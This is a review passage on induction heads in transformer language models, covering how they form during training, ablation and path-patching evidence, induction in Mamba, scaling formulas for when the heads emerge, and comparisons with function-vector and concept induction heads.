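Twelve of the models were small, with one to six layers, and half of these had attention heads but no MLPs. Six were full-scale models that Anthropic also used for other projects, ranging from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The rest were versions of the small models, either trained only on books or used in an experiment with a modified attention mechanism.

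Olsson and colleagues computed prefix-matching scores at 200 points in the training of each small model and at 14 or 15 points for each full-scale model. Induction heads developed in every model with two or more layers, but in no ordinary one-layer model. The scores jumped abruptly within a window that the team put at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training text, or about 1 to 3 billion for the small models. For the large models, this window was only 1 to 2% of the way through training. In the same window, the training loss showed a visible bump, and the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

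The evidence for a sudden change is much better in the small models. The team saved the full-scale models at intervals that doubled each time, so in most of them the snapshots nearest the window fall at about 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens. A change spread over two billion tokens would look the same there as an abrupt one.

The 34 models are also less varied than they might appear, because the team trained each model only once, and all models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order. The books-only models went through the same change, and they are the main check that the result doesn't depend on one body of text.

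To find out what formation depends on, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture. Normally an earlier head has to supply the previous token to the induction head's keys. In the altered models, every head instead blends each key with the one before it:

kⱼ′ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

The number s lies between 0 and 1, and each head learns its own value during training. These "smeared" keys already contain information about the previous token, so one layer should be enough for induction. As predicted, a one-layer model with smeared keys went through the sudden change, and a two-layer model with them went through it earlier than its ordinary counterpart. In small models, a lack of access to the previous token seems to prevent or delay induction. The team did not try smeared keys in models with more than two layers.

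### Attention patterns, outputs and causes

Showing that a model's predictions depend on a head requires an intervention such as an ablation, and neither the prefix-matching score nor the copy score is a substitute for one.

Identifying induction heads by their attention patterns alone can be misleading. In full-scale models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copy scores. These heads attend to the same token that an induction head would, but lower its logit. Copy scores also vary a lot among the heads that do qualify as induction heads. In the 40-layer model, one has a copy score of 0.89 and another only 0.20, although the second has the higher prefix-matching score (0.85 against 0.75). *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that, in Pythia, a probe based only on the prefix-matching pattern was worse at identifying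 the training examples that promote induction than a probe of the whole head.

The causal evidence in the survey comes from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, all in small models. The team ran each model once and recorded its attention weights, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the recorded weights kept fixed. This removes the information the head passes on without changing where later heads attend. In the attention-only models, almost all the benefit from earlier text appeared to come from the induction heads. In the models with MLPs, the team considered the same result only suggestive, because MLPs can interact with heads in ways that single ablations don't capture.

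No such test exists for the full-scale models, because the computation required grows faster than model size. A larger model has more heads to ablate, and each run takes more computation, so a model with 1,000 times the parameters needs roughly 10,000 times the computation. Olsson and colleagues therefore describe their evidence for large models as mainly correlational. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still cites ablations in the attention-only model when describing the causal evidence. GPT-2 small is a partial exception, since path patching on the IOI task showed that previous token heads affect the induction heads' keys.

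### Where the heads sit

Induction heads have no fixed depth, absolute or relative, across the models in this survey, except that a standard induction head can't be in the first layer. In the small attention-only models, they form in the last layer. In the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, they form more often in the second-to-last layer. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most are before the halfway point. When a head is early, more layers can build on its output. In GPT-2 small, for example, the S-inhibition heads use the output of the induction heads in layers 5 and 6.

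Tom Lieberum tested for induction heads in models from outside Anthropic and described the results in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. He gave GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book twice and checked where the heads attended and which logits they raised. Likely induction heads appeared mostly from the middle layers onwards, for example in layer 21 of 48 in GPT-2-XL. In the clearest cases, virtually every token in the repeated paragraph attended to the token that had followed its first occurrence.

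### Gemma, Llama and GPT-2-XL

Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, looked for induction in three larger models without searching for individual heads. The models were GPT-2-XL, Google's Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers). The input was a sequence of 64 random tokens followed by the same sequence. Luick slightly shrank one token's vector before the first layer, typically by 5% in the Gemma experiments, and measured how much the vectors at later positions changed as they passed through the model.

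Suppose "cat sat" appears twice in the sequence, 64 tokens apart, and the first "sat" is altered. In Gemma's early layers, the later position that changes most is the second "sat", so the model is relating two copies of the same token. In later layers, the position that changes most is the second "cat", one token earlier. The model has to predict "sat" at that position, so information about the first "sat" has reached the place where it is used for induction.

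All three models showed this shift from 64 to 63 positions. In Gemma-2-2B it happened between roughly layers 15 and 20, and in GPT-2-XL it happened smoothly between layers 15 and 30. In Llama-3.2-3B the peak moved several times in the early layers before it settled. The result doesn't depend on the size of the disturbance, because doubling a weak disturbance doubled the response.

Luick's evidence is partly causal, since altering one token produced the change at another. But it shows only that information moves between the positions induction would connect, not which components carry it. In Gemma, the MLPs contributed about as much to the signal as the attention heads, so the signal can't be attributed to induction heads alone. Luick also tested only random tokens.

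*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) supplies the missing head scores for Gemma-2-2B. Head 0 in layer 15 has the highest induction score of the model's 208 heads, at 0.94, and the study also identifies induction heads in layers 4, 17 and 22. Layers 15 and 17 fall within the range where Luick's peak shifts, and attention in layer 22 produced one of the two most noticeable jumps in Luick's signal. The two methods agree fairly well on where induction happens in this model. Showing that these heads cause the shift would require removing them and repeating Luick's measurement.

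### Other recent open models

Researchers in 2026 often scored induction heads while studying something else. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) scored them to check that the heads involved in agreeing with a user's opinion were not simply induction heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 7 of 1,024 heads passed tests of both prefix matching and copying. The threshold for each test was the 95th percentile of the model's own heads, so about 51 heads pass each test by construction. If the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would still pass both. Seven is more than that, but a relative threshold will nearly always turn up a few "induction heads", and the count is weak evidence of how strong they are.

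*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three Pythia models with three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, scoring heads only by the attention they paid to the induction target. Pythia-160M had one dominant head, in layer 8, which fits the finding in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) that induction in this model is concentrated in a few heads. The larger Pythia models had more high-scoring heads, scattered across the layers. The Qwen2.5 models had fewer, grouped in the middle and later layers.

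The study links this contrast to grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses and Pythia doesn't. In grouped-query attention, several heads share their keys and values. The link is hard to establish from two model families that also differ in training data. Gemma-2-2B is evidence against a simple version of the explanation, since it also uses grouped-query attention and has induction heads as far apart as layers 4 and 22.

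Induction scores from different studies often can't be compared. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) found the highest average score in Mistral and the lowest in Qwen, among four families that also included Llama and Gemma. But the average for Mistral-7B was about 0.5, and most heads within a model scored about the same. On Olsson and colleagues' scale, a typical head would then put half its attention on the induction target. Other studies found only small groups of specialised heads, so this score probably measures something else. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) multiplies a prefix-matching score by a copying score and uses only digits, operators and common mathematical tokens. Its best Gemma head scores 0.44, which would be modest for prefix matching alone but may not be for a product of two scores.

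*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) applied the test to speech tokens as well as text tokens. It used prefix matching alone as a proxy for induction heads, while acknowledging that identifying them should in principle involve copying too. Scores on random and well-formed sequences had similar distributions across the heads, which is some reassurance that random tokens are not a misleading test of where heads attend.

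### Induction without attention heads

Mamba is a type of language model without attention heads. A transformer keeps a vector for every earlier token and can retrieve information from any of them. A Mamba layer instead keeps a fixed-size summary, called its state, and updates it at each token. Each layer also has a short convolution, which mixes the current token with the three before it.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, traced how a Mamba model with 24 layers and 130 million parameters completes [A][B]…[A] with [B]. (This is a different team from the one that found the IOI circuit.) They used path patching, with replacement values from sequences containing a different A or B, and measured how far the logit of B fell. They averaged over 128 random sequences for each condition and placed the two A's between 8 and 128 tokens apart. They worked backwards in three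 steps:

1. They replaced the state just before the second A, one layer at a time. In layer 17 this lowered the logit of B by 8.1 to 10.2, depending on the distance. Layer 20 had a weaker effect, between 0.7 and 2.0.
2. They replaced the inputs to the layer 17 state, one position at a time. Only the input at the token after B mattered much, with a fall of 9.1 to 16.8.
3. They replaced what the convolution had mixed into that input. Changing B's contribution lowered the logit by 9.1 to 15.2, and changing A's lowered it by 8.3 to 11.4.

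So the convolution combines A and B at the token after B, and layer 17 stores the pair in its state until A appears again. The team considers the layers other than 17 and 20 mostly irrelevant, although replacing layer 12's state lowered the logit by about 2 at the two longest distances.

Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. Both attach a token to the one before it, store the pair, and use the first token to retrieve the second. Mamba's convolution replaces the previous token head, much as smeared keys did in the one-layer transformers. The previous token reached the keys by a shorter route in those transformers, but it would be odd to call their algorithm different for that reason alone.

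Unlike an induction head, which searches earlier positions once A returns, Mamba has to store the pair before it is clear whether A will return. Mamba also stores the pair one token late, and the team doesn't know why. The architecture doesn't require the delay, because the convolution's input at B's position already includes both A and B. The patching experiments cover only how the pair gets into the state. The claim that the second A retrieves B by matching the stored A is an inference from how Mamba layers work, and the team describes its comparison of the circuits as qualitative.

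Mamba and transformers use different parts to carry out the same algorithm, if that algorithm is described as "pair neighbouring tokens, then look up the second by the first". Mamba may even be closer to the standard induction circuit than some transformers are. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 models also use an alternative route through position information, which never attaches the first token to the second. Grouping mechanisms by algorithm rather than architecture would therefore put Mamba, not this route, with the standard circuit. So far, the Mamba result rests on one small model.

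| Models | Test | Result | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformers, 2–6 layers (Olsson and colleagues) | Prefix-matching and copy scores; ablation of single heads | Induction heads in every model; removing them reduces the benefit from earlier text | Attention pattern, output and causal |
| Full-scale transformers, 4–40 layers (Olsson and colleagues) | Prefix-matching and copy scores | Induction heads in every model | Attention pattern and output |
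| GPT-2 and GPT-Neo (Lieberum) | Attention and effect on logits in a repeated paragraph | Likely induction heads, mostly from the middle layers on | Attention pattern and output |
| GPT-2 small (IOI study) | Path patching | Previous token heads act on the induction heads' keys | Causal, on one task |
| GPT-2-XL, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B (Luick) | Small change to one input token | Induction signature in all three | Causal for the behaviour, not for any head |
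| Gemma-2-2B (*Attention Mean Fields*) | Induction score of all 208 heads | Strongest head scores 0.94 | Behavioural score, no ablation |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement*) | Prefix matching and copying, relative thresholds | 7 of 1,024 heads pass both | Attention pattern and output |
| Three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models (*Architecture, Not Scale*) | Attention to the induction target | Scattered in larger Pythia models, grouped in Qwen2.5 | Attention pattern |
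| Mamba, 130 million parameters (Wang, Ge and colleagues) | Path patching | Layer 17 state carries the pair | Causal, no heads involved |

The causal evidence about particular heads comes from small models. There is good evidence that larger models perform induction and contain heads with the right attention pattern, but much less evidence that these heads explain the induction.

### Why the heads form suddenly

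Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, investigated the sudden change by interfering with models during training. They used two-layer attention-only transformers, and images and labels instead of text. Each sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give that character's label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model had to look back for the answer instead of memorising it. For a long time it guessed between the two labels in the sequence and was right half the time. Then accuracy jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

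The team divided the mechanism into five steps:

1. A head in the first layer attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's identity into the current position.
3. A head in the second layer reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the residual stream.
4. Its query matches the key that carries the same identity.
5. It copies the label it attends to into the output.

To find out which of these steps delay the others, Singh and colleagues "clamped" some of them, supplying the finished version from the start of training and letting the model learn the rest. If the loss still stays flat and then drops suddenly, the remaining steps must depend on one another, whereas a smooth fall means that they don't.

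Without clamping, the drop in loss took about 200,000 training iterations. Supplying step 1 made little difference to the drop's shape, but supplying both first-layer steps shortened it to about 75,000 iterations. When the model had only copying left to learn, the loss fell smoothly. When the team supplied only copying, a short plateau remained, followed by a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations. Supplying the first layer as well as copying made the curve nearly smooth again.

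The team concluded from this that three parts have to combine: the previous token head, the matching of queries to keys, and copying. Earlier researchers had focused on the first two because they assumed copying was easy to learn.

A simple calculation illustrates how three parts that each improve smoothly can together produce a sudden change. Suppose the model's output is the product a · b · c, the correct value is 1, and training reduces ½(1 − abc)². Training then increases a at a rate proportional to (1 − abc) · bc, which is about 0.01 when all three numbers are 0.1 and about 0.22 when they are all 0.5. Each number grows slowly while the other two are small, so learning plateaus until all three have grown a little, then speeds up. Singh and colleagues used a version of this model with vectors in place of single numbers and proved that it has a plateau of this kind. They present it as a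 likely explanation of the change in their transformers.

The separation also shows how the data affect timing. Induction heads formed later when the data had more kinds of characters, because matching took longer to learn, and when the data had more labels, because copying took much longer. In each case, the other step was not slowed. The team suggests that a larger vocabulary might also delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but did not test this on text.

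In these experiments, all eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point, but that head still reached 98% with the other seven switched off. Any one of the eight could learn the task when the team disabled the others throughout training, though it took longer, so the extra heads apparently speed up learning without being necessary. These models had no dropout, which adds to the evidence that heads can back one another up without it. Because other heads can compensate for a removed one, the single-head ablations in the survey of 34 models may understate the role of induction heads.

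### Predicting when they form

Published figures for when induction heads form range from 64 million training tokens to several billion. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trace much of this variation to batch size (the number of sequences a model processes before each update of its weights) and context size (the number of tokens in each sequence).

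They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on a billion tokens of English web text, mostly with two layers and 50 million parameters. They varied the batch size from 4 to 512 and the context size from 4 to 2,048. In each run they plotted the highest prefix-matching score of any head over time, approximated the curve with straight segments, and took the first bend as the moment of emergence. The following formula fits the results:

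U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of weight updates before induction heads emerge, B is the batch size and C is the context size. T is a constant, e^13.26 or about 574,000, which the team estimated from the data along with the two exponents. Each update uses B × C tokens, so the number of training tokens at emergence is

N = U × B × C = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

With a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, B^0.37 is about 2.79 and C^0.62 about 73.5, so U is 574,000 / 205, or roughly 2,800 updates. At 16,384 tokens per update, that is about 46 million tokens. With a batch size of 512, induction heads should emerge after only about 780 updates, but those updates use more than 400 million tokens. A larger batch therefore makes the heads appear after fewer updates but more tokens, which is one reason why figures in tokens disagree so much.

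The formula omits model size because it had no significant effect. The predicted and observed token counts correlate at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Aoyama and colleagues trained some of these models themselves, none larger than 350 million parameters, and used existing Pythia models for the rest. To check that the result didn't depend on the random seed, they repeated six combinations of batch and context size with two more seeds. The emergence points varied little among the three seeds, and the formula fitted each seed's results well when they estimated its constants separately.

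Applying the formula to models trained by other researchers is a harder test. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had a context size of 8,192 and used about a million tokens per update, which implies a batch size of a little over 120. The formula predicts a change after about 360 updates, or 360 million tokens, but the observed change came at 1 to 3 billion tokens, between three and eight times later. Some of the gap may be a matter of definition, since the formula predicts the start of the rise. The context size was also well beyond the range tested in the main experiments, and the learning rate was still increasing over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which could have slowed learning. The constant T probably depends on such settings, so the formula is more reliable for comparing runs within one training setup than for predicting when induction heads will form in an arbitrary model.

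The formula also applies only if induction heads form, which depends on the text. They did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Short passages seldom contain the same pair of tokens twice, so Aoyama and colleagues varied the amount of repetition while keeping batch and context size fixed. More repetition led to stronger induction heads but did not significantly change when they emerged.

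They then trained 60 models on artificial text, varying two properties separately. Frequency is how often a token that began an earlier pair appears again, and reliability is how often the same token then follows it. Reliability mattered more. At a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed whenever reliability was 0.3 or higher, but at a reliability of 0.1 they never formed, even at a frequency of 0.9. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains as many repeated pairs as text with the values reversed, but copying the earlier continuation is usually right only in the first case.

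Repetition alone was not enough either. In a further experiment, no head reached a high prefix-matching score when each token was statistically independent of the one before it, even with both values at 0.9. Lieberum, however, had found that models easily learn induction from contexts of only four tokens if the dataset is designed for it. The failure at 16 tokens of web text therefore probably reflects how rarely copying helps in such short passages, rather than a limit of the transformer.

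## Do induction heads do the same work in every model?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might carry out most of the in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning is the use of text in the prompt to make better predictions without changing the model's weights. Their proposal goes further than saying that induction heads are present, since a model can contain induction heads that explain little of what it does.

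Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. One is few-shot accuracy, which is how often the model solves a new case of a task after seeing several solved examples in the prompt. The other compares predictions early and late in a text, since a model with more text to draw on should predict better. Olsson and colleagues used the second, measuring how far the loss (the model's prediction error) falls between the 50th and 500th tokens. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, call this the token-loss difference to distinguish it from few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues preferred it because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but for the same reason it can't show which abilities improve.

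### The case for induction heads as the main mechanism

The token-loss difference was below 0.15 nats before the sudden change early in training and about 0.4 nats after it. It stayed at that level for the rest of training, both in tiny models and in the one with 13 billion parameters. More than 75% of the final value appeared in the same window as the induction heads. Predictions of individual tokens fit this explanation. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at the first "Mrs Potter". Both earlier uses of "Mrs" came before "Dursley", so a head that continues repeated text would wrongly predict "Dursley" again.

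The timing may instead mark the point at which a model first combines attention heads across layers, which would produce induction heads and other multi-head mechanisms together. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative for large models, which have more heads to spare for other mechanisms. The constant drop of 0.4 nats also doesn't rule out a later change of mechanism, because the loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, and the same drop is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting point.

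The team's ablations are conclusive only for small attention-only models. In small models with MLPs, the team rates them as strong evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only medium evidence that they account for most of it. For large models, the claim that they account for most of it rests on correlation and extrapolation. All the measurements look alike in small and large models, so if the mechanism changes with size, they don't detect the change.

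Olsson and colleagues also looked for induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that do more than copy literally. The head with a copy score of only 0.20 is useful for translation. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it attends to the earlier word whose translation comes next, even where the word order differs. Another head handles lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number stands for a combination of month or colour with animal or fruit. At the colon, it puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the right combination. Both heads also pass the test on random tokens. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads apply the induction rule to meanings instead of exact tokens, which could make them useful for few-shot tasks. The idea is plausible, but a few selected examples without ablations don't show how much few-shot learning depends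 on these heads.

### Removing induction heads from Llama and InternLM

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) measured few-shot accuracy in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked all heads by prefix-matching score, without testing for copying, and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about ten of 1,024 heads. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

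Some of the tasks use patterns that the models were unlikely to know from training. In the repetition task, the model has to label a letter sequence "Foo" if two letters alternate, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters are random. In the word-pair task, "grape shark" (fruit, animal) is "Foo" and "couch soldier" (furniture, profession) is "Bar". No example began with the same word as the query, so the model could not find the answer by matching that word. A harder version has four kinds of pairs and four labels. The table shows accuracy in percent, with ten examples in the prompt for the two-label tasks and twenty for the four-label task.

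| Model and task | Full model | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Induction pattern blocked in the same heads | 1% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 99.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 59.8 | 76.5 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 86.9 |
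| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 88.2 | 94.6 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 65.4 | 76.8 |

Removing 3% of the heads reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the repetition task to 51.5%, close to guessing, while removing a random 3% left it at 79.7%. The effects were smaller in InternLM2-20B, where accuracy on the same task was still 72.5%.

On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improve accuracy over none. When the model had to tell subjective from objective sentences, removing 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads, targeting induction heads, eliminated 63.8% of this benefit, compared with 11.8% for random heads. In sentiment classification, the same removal made the model slightly worse with ten examples than with none. In hate-speech detection, however, removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random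 ones. On nearly all tasks, accuracy with examples fell more than accuracy without examples, which suggests that induction heads matter for using examples in particular.

For the "blocked" column, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but prevented each token from attending to tokens that had followed an earlier token of the same category. After "grape shark: Foo", for instance, a later fruit can't attend to "shark", and a later colon can't attend to "Foo". In Llama-3-8B, this did nearly as much damage as removing the heads. In InternLM2-20B, blocking did more damage than removal on every pattern task, perhaps because a blocked head has to attend somewhere else and writes misleading information, while a removed head contributes a neutral average. They tried blocking only on the pattern tasks, and they note that ablating one mechanism can't rule out others.

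Induction heads may not do the same work in every model. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that removing three induction heads improved performance on repetition, recursion and centre-embedding tasks, although Llama-3.1-8B broke down easily when it lost induction heads.

### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with a rival explanation of few-shot learning. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, which researchers extract from a few attention heads while the model works through examples. If the task is to give antonyms, adding the vector to a prompt without any examples can make the model produce antonyms. The heads that supply it are called function-vector heads, or FV heads. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt score each head in three steps:

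1. Average the head's output over many prompts for one task, each with ten solved examples.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that they no longer show what the task is.
3. Replace the head's output on the shuffled prompts with the average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

FV score = P(correct answer, head replaced) − P(correct answer, head unchanged)

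The score is then averaged over tasks. A high score means the head's output alone restores some of the task information that shuffling destroyed.

The team studied twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama-2-7B. In seven of the twelve, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by FV score had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was between 5 and 15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, FV heads have higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads, and induction heads rank about as high on FV score.

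Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1 and 20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the FV heads. Removing FV heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. But the sets of FV and induction heads overlapped more as more heads were removed, so some of this drop could come from heads with both functions.

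They therefore repeated the experiment with what they call exclusion. When removing induction heads, they spared any head in the top 2% by FV score, and when removing FV heads, they spared any in the top 2% by induction score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did, while removing the remaining FV heads still reduced it substantially. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind of head had similar effects.

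The token-loss difference gave a different result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing FV heads did, though the contrast was less clear in the largest models. This supports Olsson and colleagues' claim, on the measure they used, in models far larger than those they ablated. The result is plausible because repeated text is common. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) counted 31.7% of the 41.7 billion tokens in its training data as predictable by copying what followed an earlier match.

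Yin and Steinhardt also followed the seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads around step 16,000. Many of the eventual FV heads had high induction scores early on, which declined as their FV scores rose, and no heads changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may perform both functions at once, and their induction scores may fall because their attention becomes more varied. The ablations suggest that this is not the full explanation, since FV heads with low induction scores matter a great deal. The stepping-stone account is also incomplete, because some FV heads never had high induction scores.

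FV heads also differ from one another. In three Pythia models, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected candidate heads by their sensitivity to the labels in the examples and found that some of them work against the correct answer. Removing a whole group of these heads may therefore combine helpful and harmful effects.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The measurements mostly agree, and the disagreement is about how to explain them. Before excluding FV heads from their ablations, Yin and Steinhardt also found that removing induction heads does more damage than removing random ones. Crosbie and Shutova's control rules out the possibility that any ten heads from the same layers would matter as much, but the induction heads could still matter because some of them are also FV heads. Excluding FV heads tests this, so the most direct way to settle the disagreement would be to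 repeat the Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B ablations with FV heads spared.

Blocking the induction pattern doesn't fully settle the question. Every label in the word-pair prompts follows a colon, so the intervention stops a later colon from attending to any of the earlier labels. This would also impair an FV head that collects information about the task from the labels. Exact induction also can't choose between "Foo" and "Bar", because both have followed a colon. The choice has to depend on some information about the rest of the line, so Crosbie and Shutova describe the matching as "fuzzy".

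Yin and Steinhardt select FV heads by their effect on few-shot answers but select induction heads by their attention on random tokens. This makes FV heads look more important for few-shot tasks, although using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces the problem. Exclusion can also understate the role of induction. If a head builds a function vector partly by matching earlier examples, exclusion attributes the head's whole effect to the function vector.

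*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) suggests that the two mechanisms can be hard to separate. It examines off-by-one addition, in which the examples add one to every sum (1 + 1 = 3). The heads involved resemble induction heads in how they connect to other heads, but at the equals sign they write the function "+1" instead of a copied token. Each head supplies a different piece of that function. Path patching gave promising evidence of the same mechanism in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models.

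The two studies also used different tasks. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the answer was always one of the labels already in the prompt, so a model could produce it by copying. Yin and Steinhardt's tasks include giving antonyms, where the right word usually isn't in the prompt. A head that copies tokens should matter more in the first kind of task.

### Heads that pass the same test

Both teams follow Olsson and colleagues in identifying induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher with six months of interpretability work at Redwood Research, warns against confusing this behavioural definition with the two-head mechanism that Elhage and colleagues traced in a two-layer model. It suggests that some heads perform complicated processing on natural text and fall back on induction when the tokens are random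 and repetition is the only pattern they can use.

In GPT-2 small, for example, heads 5.5 and 6.9, which mark the position of the repeated name in the IOI circuit, rank in the top 10% on both prefix matching and copying, as do name movers 9.6 and 9.9. By the behavioural definition, all four could count as induction heads, though they do different jobs in the circuit. The test can also miss relevant heads. In a comment on the post, its author reports that some heads in GPT-2 small depend heavily on distant text but have low induction scores.

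Even induction heads in the same layer can differ. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, examined a cluster of induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times, so that each token had several earlier copies. Head 1 attended mostly to the latest repetition, head 6 to the first, and head 4 about equally to all of them. Head 7 also attended to the tokens around the expected one. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the words of the third repetition, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it.

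Saanum and Schulz then mixed three scrambled versions of the phrase in one prompt. The versions contained the same tokens in different orders, so matching the current token alone couldn't distinguish them. Most of the heads still attended mainly to earlier copies of the right version, and head 7 began doing so after about three repetitions. These heads must receive information about more than the current token and the one before each candidate. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) traces such information to "context matching heads". Removing these made induction heads worse at learning which earlier tokens to attend to, and it reduced the model's accuracy much more than removing random heads did. Saanum and Schulz's own evidence consists only of attention patterns in one model, so it doesn't show how much the differences between the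 heads affect the model's predictions.

### Copying tokens and copying words

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that induction heads differ in what they copy. A rare word such as "waxwing" may consist of several tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing". A token induction head copies only the next token, "w". The team looked for heads that copy the whole word and called them concept induction heads.

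Their test uses a prompt in which random tokens come before "waxwing" and then appear again, followed by "w". An altered prompt replaces everything in the first half, including "waxwing", with different random tokens. The team takes a head's output just before the final "w" in the original prompt, inserts it at the same position in the altered one, and measures whether the probability of "ax" rises. A head that carries only the next token, "w", should not raise the probability of "ax", which comes one token later. For token induction heads, the team uses random tokens in place of the word and measures the probability of the next token.

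In Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the two rankings had little overlap and the scores were uncorrelated. Concept heads tend to attend to the last token of a word, while token heads attend to the token they are about to copy. A few heads do some of both.

Feucht and colleagues then removed each kind of head. In Llama-2-7B, removing concept heads reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but did not affect literal copying. Without token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. It could copy a list of English words after either kind was removed, because the other kind was enough. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy. Llama-3-8B, asked to copy a Python loop with token heads removed, wrote an equivalent one-line version. The effects of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

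This division helps explain the disagreement about few-shot learning. Labels such as "Foo" are arbitrary strings that a model has to reproduce exactly, and token heads do this copying. Antonyms and translations depend on meaning, so removing heads chosen for their behaviour on random tokens should hurt performance less on those tasks. But Crosbie and Shutova also found large effects with ordinary labels such as "Yes" and "No", which the division doesn't explain.

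In translation, concept heads supply the word to translate, while FV heads supply the task. The two kinds of head overlap in both Llama models, where the strongest concept head is also the strongest FV head, but the correlation across all heads is weak. To separate their roles, the team moved the output of concept heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt about "child" into a Japanese–Chinese prompt, and Llama-2-7B wrote the Chinese word for "child". Moving the output of FV heads instead changed the language but not the meaning.

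### What changes from model to model

Even the effect of induction heads on simple copying varies between models. *Reading Without a Reader* reports induction scores of at least 0.87 for the strongest head in each of eight small models. Removing that head significantly reduced a measure of copying in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but the effect was weak or not significant in GPT-2 models. In Pythia-70M, removing the MLP in the same layer did more damage than removing the head. Where the effect was weak, other induction heads may have compensated.

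Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, training three models on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. One was an ordinary 3-billion-parameter transformer with 36 layers. The second started with four layers and grew to 36 by duplicating layers during training, which also duplicated early induction heads. The third reached the same depth by running an eight-layer block twice. Removing the top induction heads reduced few-shot performance and raised the loss on later tokens more in the second and third models than in the ordinary one. FV heads also remained important. The importance of induction heads therefore depends on how a model acquires its layers.

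Giving a model another way to copy can reduce the number of induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a dedicated copying component to models with 1.7 billion parameters. On sequences of 128 tokens, these models had four heads with induction scores above 0.3, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and they were better at copying random sequences.

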